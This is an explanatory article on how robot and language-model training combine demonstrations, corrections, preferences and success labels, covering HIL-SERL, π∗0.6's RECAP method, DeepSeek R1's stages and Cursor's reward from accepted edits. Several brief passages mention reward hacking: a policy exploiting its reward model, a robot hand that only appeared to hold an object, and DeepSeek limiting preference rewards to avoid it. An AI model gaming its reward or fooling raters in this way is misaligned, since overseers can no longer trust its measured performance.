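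A designer without a reward function can use state distance or RACE to shortlist policies, then ask people to rate trials of each one. She should define success beforehand, as Kim and colleagues did when they required an apple to come to rest fully inside a bowl, and the raters shouldn't know which policy they are watching. If the task has no clear point of success, the raters can compare attempts by different shortlisted policies instead.

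She can also hold back some of the teacher's judgments from training and check whether the reward model predicts them. This tests the model only on behaviour similar to what the teacher saw. The final policy may have found a new way to exploit the reward model, so new judgments of the final candidates are better evidence. Raters may also miss the same things the teacher missed, as with the robot hand that only appeared to hold an object, so a second camera angle can help more than extra raters.

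Small differences between finalists take many trials to detect. If one policy succeeds 80% of the time and another 70%, and each gets 30 trials, the worse policy will match or beat the better one more than a fifth of the time. Detecting the difference with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 290 trials per policy. Sequential tests can reduce this number by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The designer then needs new trials to estimate the chosen policy's success rate, because the winner's score in the selection trials tends to be too high.

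## How do working systems combine the signals?

Most working systems use several signals in sequence, because each one makes the next more useful. Demonstrations make the agent competent enough that its own attempts are worth judging. Corrections then address the mistakes it makes when acting alone, and preferences, success labels or a measured reward can improve it beyond what its teachers showed. Small experiments with simulated teachers support parts of this order. Larger systems that use it get impressive results, but studies of them seldom isolate each signal's contribution.

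### One demonstration, then questions

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* tested a combination of demonstrations and comparisons on a driving game, a lunar lander and a simulated robot arm. The method modeled the reward as a weighted sum of three or four known features, such as a car's speed and its distance from other cars. It first estimated the weights from demonstrations, then refined the estimate by asking a simulated teacher to compare pairs of trajectories.

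With one demonstration and 10 comparisons, the learner estimated the weights as well as it did with 30 comparisons alone in the driving game, 35 on the lander and 20 on the arm, so the demonstration replaced 10 to 25 comparisons. If the program takes 45 seconds to generate each pair, as it did when people used the system, that saves 8 to 19 minutes. If each comparison takes four seconds, it saves less than two minutes, which may be less than recording the demonstration takes.

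More demonstrations didn't always help. Three worked better than one on the lander and, early on, in the driving game. On the arm, three were worse than one, though still better than none. Good demonstrations were harder to produce there, and each poor one made the learner more confident in the wrong weights.

In a test with a real robot arm, 15 people taught it to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and staying close to the table. Each person taught it once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They judged that the arm did the task better when it had learned from both demonstration and comparisons. When it had learned from demonstrations alone, in several cases it gave too much weight to avoiding the obstacle, and in a new layout with the obstacle closer, it sometimes didn't reach for the goal at all.

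### Why the questions should come last

The same paper proves that a learner should collect demonstrations before it chooses its questions. Suppose there are eight equally likely reward functions, numbered 1 to 8, and a demonstration would reveal whether the true one is numbered 4 or less. The learner can also ask two yes/no questions. If it asks first, it may well ask whether the number is 4 or less, since that splits the possibilities evenly. Its second question leaves two candidates, and the demonstration then adds no information. If it sees the demonstration first, it has four candidates left, and two well-chosen questions identify the right one.

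In general, the learner's total information about the weights w is

I(w; D) + I(w; q | D)

The first term is how much the demonstrations D reduce the learner's uncertainty, and the second is how much further the answers q reduce it. The first term is the same no matter when the demonstrations arrive, but the second depends on which questions the learner asks. A learner that has seen the demonstrations can still ask anything it would have asked without them, so picking the most informative question can't leave it worse off.

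This argument holds for a single question. With several questions, a program that picks each one for its immediate value may miss the best set, and according to the paper, this method has no general guarantee. The proof also assumes that the person would give the same demonstrations at either time.

### When there is nothing worth comparing

Demonstrations matter more when the agent can't find good behaviour by itself. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) was an early test. Its agent first imitated an expert, then practised using rewards from a model trained on up to 6,800 comparisons, most of them made by a program that could see the game's score.

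In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which require long exploration, agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress. In Qbert, an agent trained on demonstrations and 1,100 comparisons beat one trained on 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. Across the games, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. They hurt performance in Enduro, where the expert played poorly. In Private Eye, adding comparisons made the agent much worse than plain imitation, unless the training data also included automatic comparisons that ranked the expert's clips above the agent's early ones.

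Brown and colleagues question the usual practice of training on demonstrations first and then fine-tuning on preferences, because the reward model may lose information that only the demonstrations provided. Their method, LEOPARD, trains on all the data throughout. It ranks good demonstrations above anything the agent has done and failed ones below, so the reward model can learn from these rankings alongside ordinary comparisons.

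LEOPARD beat the two-stage method in all four simulated environments. It also learned from rankings of the demonstrations, which the two-stage method couldn't use, so the gain didn't come only from training on everything together. The best mix of signals depended on the environment. Good demonstrations alone worked best for the lunar lander and a four-legged robot, while a mixture that included failed demonstrations worked best in a grid with a cliff.

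These results are compatible with the proof about asking questions last. The proof is about the order in which a learner that never forgets a demonstration collects its data, while LEOPARD is about training a neural network, which can forget. Together they suggest collecting the signals in sequence but continuing to train on all of them, as two prominent robot systems do.

### HIL-SERL: a robot arm that practises under supervision

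Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained robot arms on tasks such as inserting a memory card, assembling a shelf and flipping an object in a pan. For each task, their system HIL-SERL usually goes through these steps:

1. An operator steers the arm for about five minutes to record some 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. A classifier learns to tell them apart from camera images, usually with over 95% accuracy. Its verdict becomes the reward.
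2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations.
3. The arm practises while the operator watches and takes over when it gets stuck or into trouble. She does this often at first and less as the arm improves.
4. A person or a scripted movement resets the task after each attempt.

The arm uses reinforcement learning while it practises. Half of each training batch comes from a store of demonstrations and corrections, and the other half from the record of practice. The operator is supposed to give short, specific corrections. If she often takes over for long periods and finishes the task herself, the agent can overestimate how promising its situation was.

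HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test attempts on each of 12 tasks. Training took between 1 and 2.5 hours for eleven of the tasks and six hours for threading a timing belt. A policy that works 97% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 100 attempts on one task, but perfect results on 12 tasks leave little doubt that the policies were very reliable under the test conditions.

Luo and colleagues compared this system with HG-DAgger, which copies corrections and ignores the reward. HG-DAgger had the same number of practice episodes and about as many corrections. In two tasks where taking over was impractical, they used ordinary cloning as the comparison instead. The imitation methods succeeded 49.7% of the time on average and took 9.6 seconds per attempt, compared with 5.4 seconds for this system.

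HIL-SERL is faster than the imitator because its discounted reward is worth more the sooner the arm succeeds. In the memory card task, the arm takes ten actions a second and the discount factor is 0.97. At the start of an attempt, a success after 4.8 seconds (HIL-SERL's average) is therefore worth 0.23, while one after 8.3 seconds (the imitator's average) is worth 0.08. Imitation learning doesn't favor speed in this way, because it trains the arm to copy its operator.

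The table shows success rates when signals were missing.

| Signals | Memory card | Car dashboard | Flipping an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward and 200 demonstrations | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Demonstrations and corrections, no reward | 29% | 41% | 46% (demonstrations only) |
| Full system | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without human guidance, the arm never found the reward. Takeovers were necessary for the dashboard task, in which two arms have to lift and align the dashboard together, but not for flipping. None of these tests kept the takeovers and removed only the initial demonstrations, so it's unclear how much the demonstrations matter once an operator can step in.

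Takeovers probably also explain much of HIL-SERL's lead over other methods that combine demonstrations with a reward. With 200 demonstrations and no takeovers, HIL-SERL inserted the memory card 48% of the time, while IBRL, one of those other methods, inserted it 75% of the time.

### π∗0.6: coffee, laundry and boxes

The robotics company Physical Intelligence uses similar signals on longer tasks. Its model π∗0.6 takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a two-armed robot. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) first trained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots, then on demonstrations of the target task. The robot then attempted that task repeatedly. People labelled each attempt as a success or failure, and in some attempts an expert operator took over to correct mistakes.

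| Task | Unassisted attempts | Attempts with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds | None |
| Folding 11 kinds of laundry | 450 | 287 |
| Making espresso | 414 | 429 |
| Assembling boxes | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each of two rounds |

The figures for boxes are less certain than the others because the main text describes the 600 attempts as autonomous, while the appendix calls them demonstrations.

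A single label for an attempt lasting several minutes gives little information about any one movement. The training method, RECAP, therefore turns the label into a reward at each step: −1 for every step, 0 for finishing successfully and a large penalty for failing. A second network learns to predict the remaining reward, which in a successful attempt is minus the number of steps left.

Suppose the network expects a shirt to take another 1,000 steps. Fifty steps later, it expects 900 more. The advantage of those 50 steps is

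−50 − 900 + 1,000 = +50

so the robot is 50 steps ahead of expectations. If it had dropped the shirt and now needed 1,100 more steps, the advantage would be −150.

RECAP then trains the policy to imitate all the data, good and bad, but attaches the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to each action. When the robot is deployed, it always receives the positive label, so it produces the kind of action that had that label in training. Typically, about 40% of the actions from the robot's attempts count as positive. For T-shirts, where the robot was already reliable but slow, the researchers raised the threshold so that only about 10% did. Corrections always count as positive, which assumes that the expert was right.

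The final model made more than twice as many successful espressos per hour as the same model trained only on demonstrations of the task, and folded more than twice as many items of varied laundry per hour. Its failure rate on these tasks was about half as high. Its success rate was above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. The number of boxes completed per hour fell after the first round and doubled after the second.

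Amin and colleagues argue that corrections alone would not have been enough, because a takeover disrupts the task, experts correct inconsistently, and subtle qualities such as speed are hard to improve this way. The T-shirt results support this. Once the robot folded almost as fast as its operators, the operators found it hard to correct the robot, but success labels alone raised its output by 50% over two rounds.

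The evidence is weaker on how much the corrections helped with the harder tasks, because the main comparisons don't separate them from the unassisted attempts. In another experiment, the robot learned to fold a shirt with the collar facing up and succeeded 97% of the time. The main text attributes this to reinforcement learning without corrections, but the appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections for the same experiment.

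The learning algorithm also made a large difference. On the T-shirt task, two standard methods given the same data as RECAP barely improved on the model trained with demonstrations.

### What changed in 2026

Newer systems keep this combination of signals and try to reduce the human work or collect more experience. UniIntervene++, which Lin and colleagues used to automate most corrections, keeps HIL-SERL's learning algorithm unchanged. In their tests, HIL-SERL succeeded 84% of the time. The tasks and the amount of practice differed from the original study, so this doesn't contradict the earlier perfect scores, but other laboratories shouldn't assume they will match those scores. *ReF-HIL* (2026) also starts with 20 demonstrations and adds human corrections, but it changes how the agent estimates the value of actions close to those a person chose.

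*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) pools experience from 96 robots. Its method and RECAP, which it is compared with, both start from the same policy, trained on demonstrations and corrections. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes another system, LWD, that combines data from several robots after deployment.

When a fleet of robots collects the data, people can't easily label every outcome. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) lists systems that replace human raters with a vision-language model that filters the attempts, or with a learned estimate of the steps remaining. These replacements can make systematic mistakes, so it helps to test each new policy before it collects more data. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that RECAP's schedule allows this because it updates the policy only between rounds of collection.

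### The stages of a language model

Language models are trained in a similar sequence. In 2025, DeepSeek published scores for each stage of R1's training. The table gives R1's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems and its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model judges answers to everyday requests. R1-Zero, which was given no worked examples, is included for comparison.

| Stage | Signal | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
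|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Verifiable rewards only | 77.9 | 24.7 |
| R1, stage 1 | A few thousand readable worked examples | 59.0 | 50.1 |
| R1, stage 2 | Verifiable rewards and a reward for consistent language | 74.0 | 55.8 |
| R1, stage 3 | About 800,000 examples, mostly the model's own filtered reasoning | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1, stage 4 | Verifiable rewards and learned preference models | 79.8 | 87.6 |

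Both models started from a base model that had learned to imitate text, and they could not have earned the rewards without it. R1-Zero went straight from that stage to training on verifiable rewards, and without a step in between, its answers were hard to read.

The worked examples fixed much of the style, but there were too few to teach the same level of mathematics. Verifiable rewards then recovered most of the lost accuracy but improved everyday answers only slightly. The third stage used the model's own successful answers as demonstrations and added examples of other work, such as writing.

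The last stage hardly changed the mathematics score but raised the AlpacaEval score by 25 points. Preferences probably caused the AlpacaEval gain, although this stage also used verifiable rewards and a model did the judging. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only briefly, at the end of the stage, to avoid reward hacking.

The order can vary. The Allen Institute for AI trained its open model Olmo 3 (2025) on demonstrations first, then preferences, then verifiable rewards. An early preference stage gives reinforcement learning a better starting policy, while a late one adjusts style after the model has learned to solve problems. In both cases, the developers train on the signals mostly one after another. Brown and colleagues see little principled use of feedback other than preferences in fine-tuning language models. They suggest that LEOPARD could combine several kinds, but they haven't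 tested it for that purpose.

### Accepted and rejected suggestions

After release, users can provide another signal simply by working. The code editor Cursor suggests edits while a programmer types, and she accepts or ignores them. In September 2025, its developers described how they used these decisions as rewards. In their example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, its expected reward is

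0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The developers released new versions frequently so that the feedback was always about the current model's behaviour.

This signal takes the programmer almost no extra effort to give, and she knows what she is trying to do. But like a chatbot user's thumbs-up, it records only immediate approval, and she may find a bug in the edit a week later.

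### Why different fields use different mixtures

The available signals depend on what people already produce in their work, how serious a mistake would be, and whether an expert can watch.

| Field | Cheap signals | Mistakes during training | Expert on hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arms | Success labels, and a few demonstrations | Usually affordable, but each needs a reset | Often, for a few hours |
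| Driving | Recordings of ordinary driving | Affordable mainly in simulation | A safety driver, who must react at once |
| Chat assistants | Users' clicks, and comparisons by people or models | Cheap before release | Rarely, for specialist questions |
| Coding agents | Tests, existing code, and accepted edits | Cheap on a disposable copy of a computer | Often, but usually after the work is done |

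A robot arm can practise on real objects if its controller limits the force it applies, as HIL-SERL's does. Each attempt takes seconds or minutes, so it is practical to collect a few hundred labels but not a few million. The arm would take too long to find its first success on its own, so it helps to start with demonstrations and have an operator nearby.

In driving, demonstrations are plentiful but mostly show uneventful trips, and the agent can't learn to avoid crashes by crashing on public roads. Human takeovers provide some of the missing data, but they require a person to watch constantly. Demonstrations can also teach the wrong driving style. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* cites evidence that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do, so a car that copied them perfectly would still need information about their preferences.

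A chat assistant can produce thousands of answers without harming anyone, so developers can collect comparisons on a large scale. But many users can't tell whether medical or legal advice is correct, which makes their comparisons less informative on those topics, and the experts who can tell are expensive.

Coding agents have the widest choice of signals. They can imitate existing code, run tests, and learn from what programmers accept. They can also practise on a disposable copy of a project. This advantage is smaller when the agent works on a live system, where deleting a database is as hard to undo as breaking a robot's gripper. There, the programmer may not check the work until the agent has finished.
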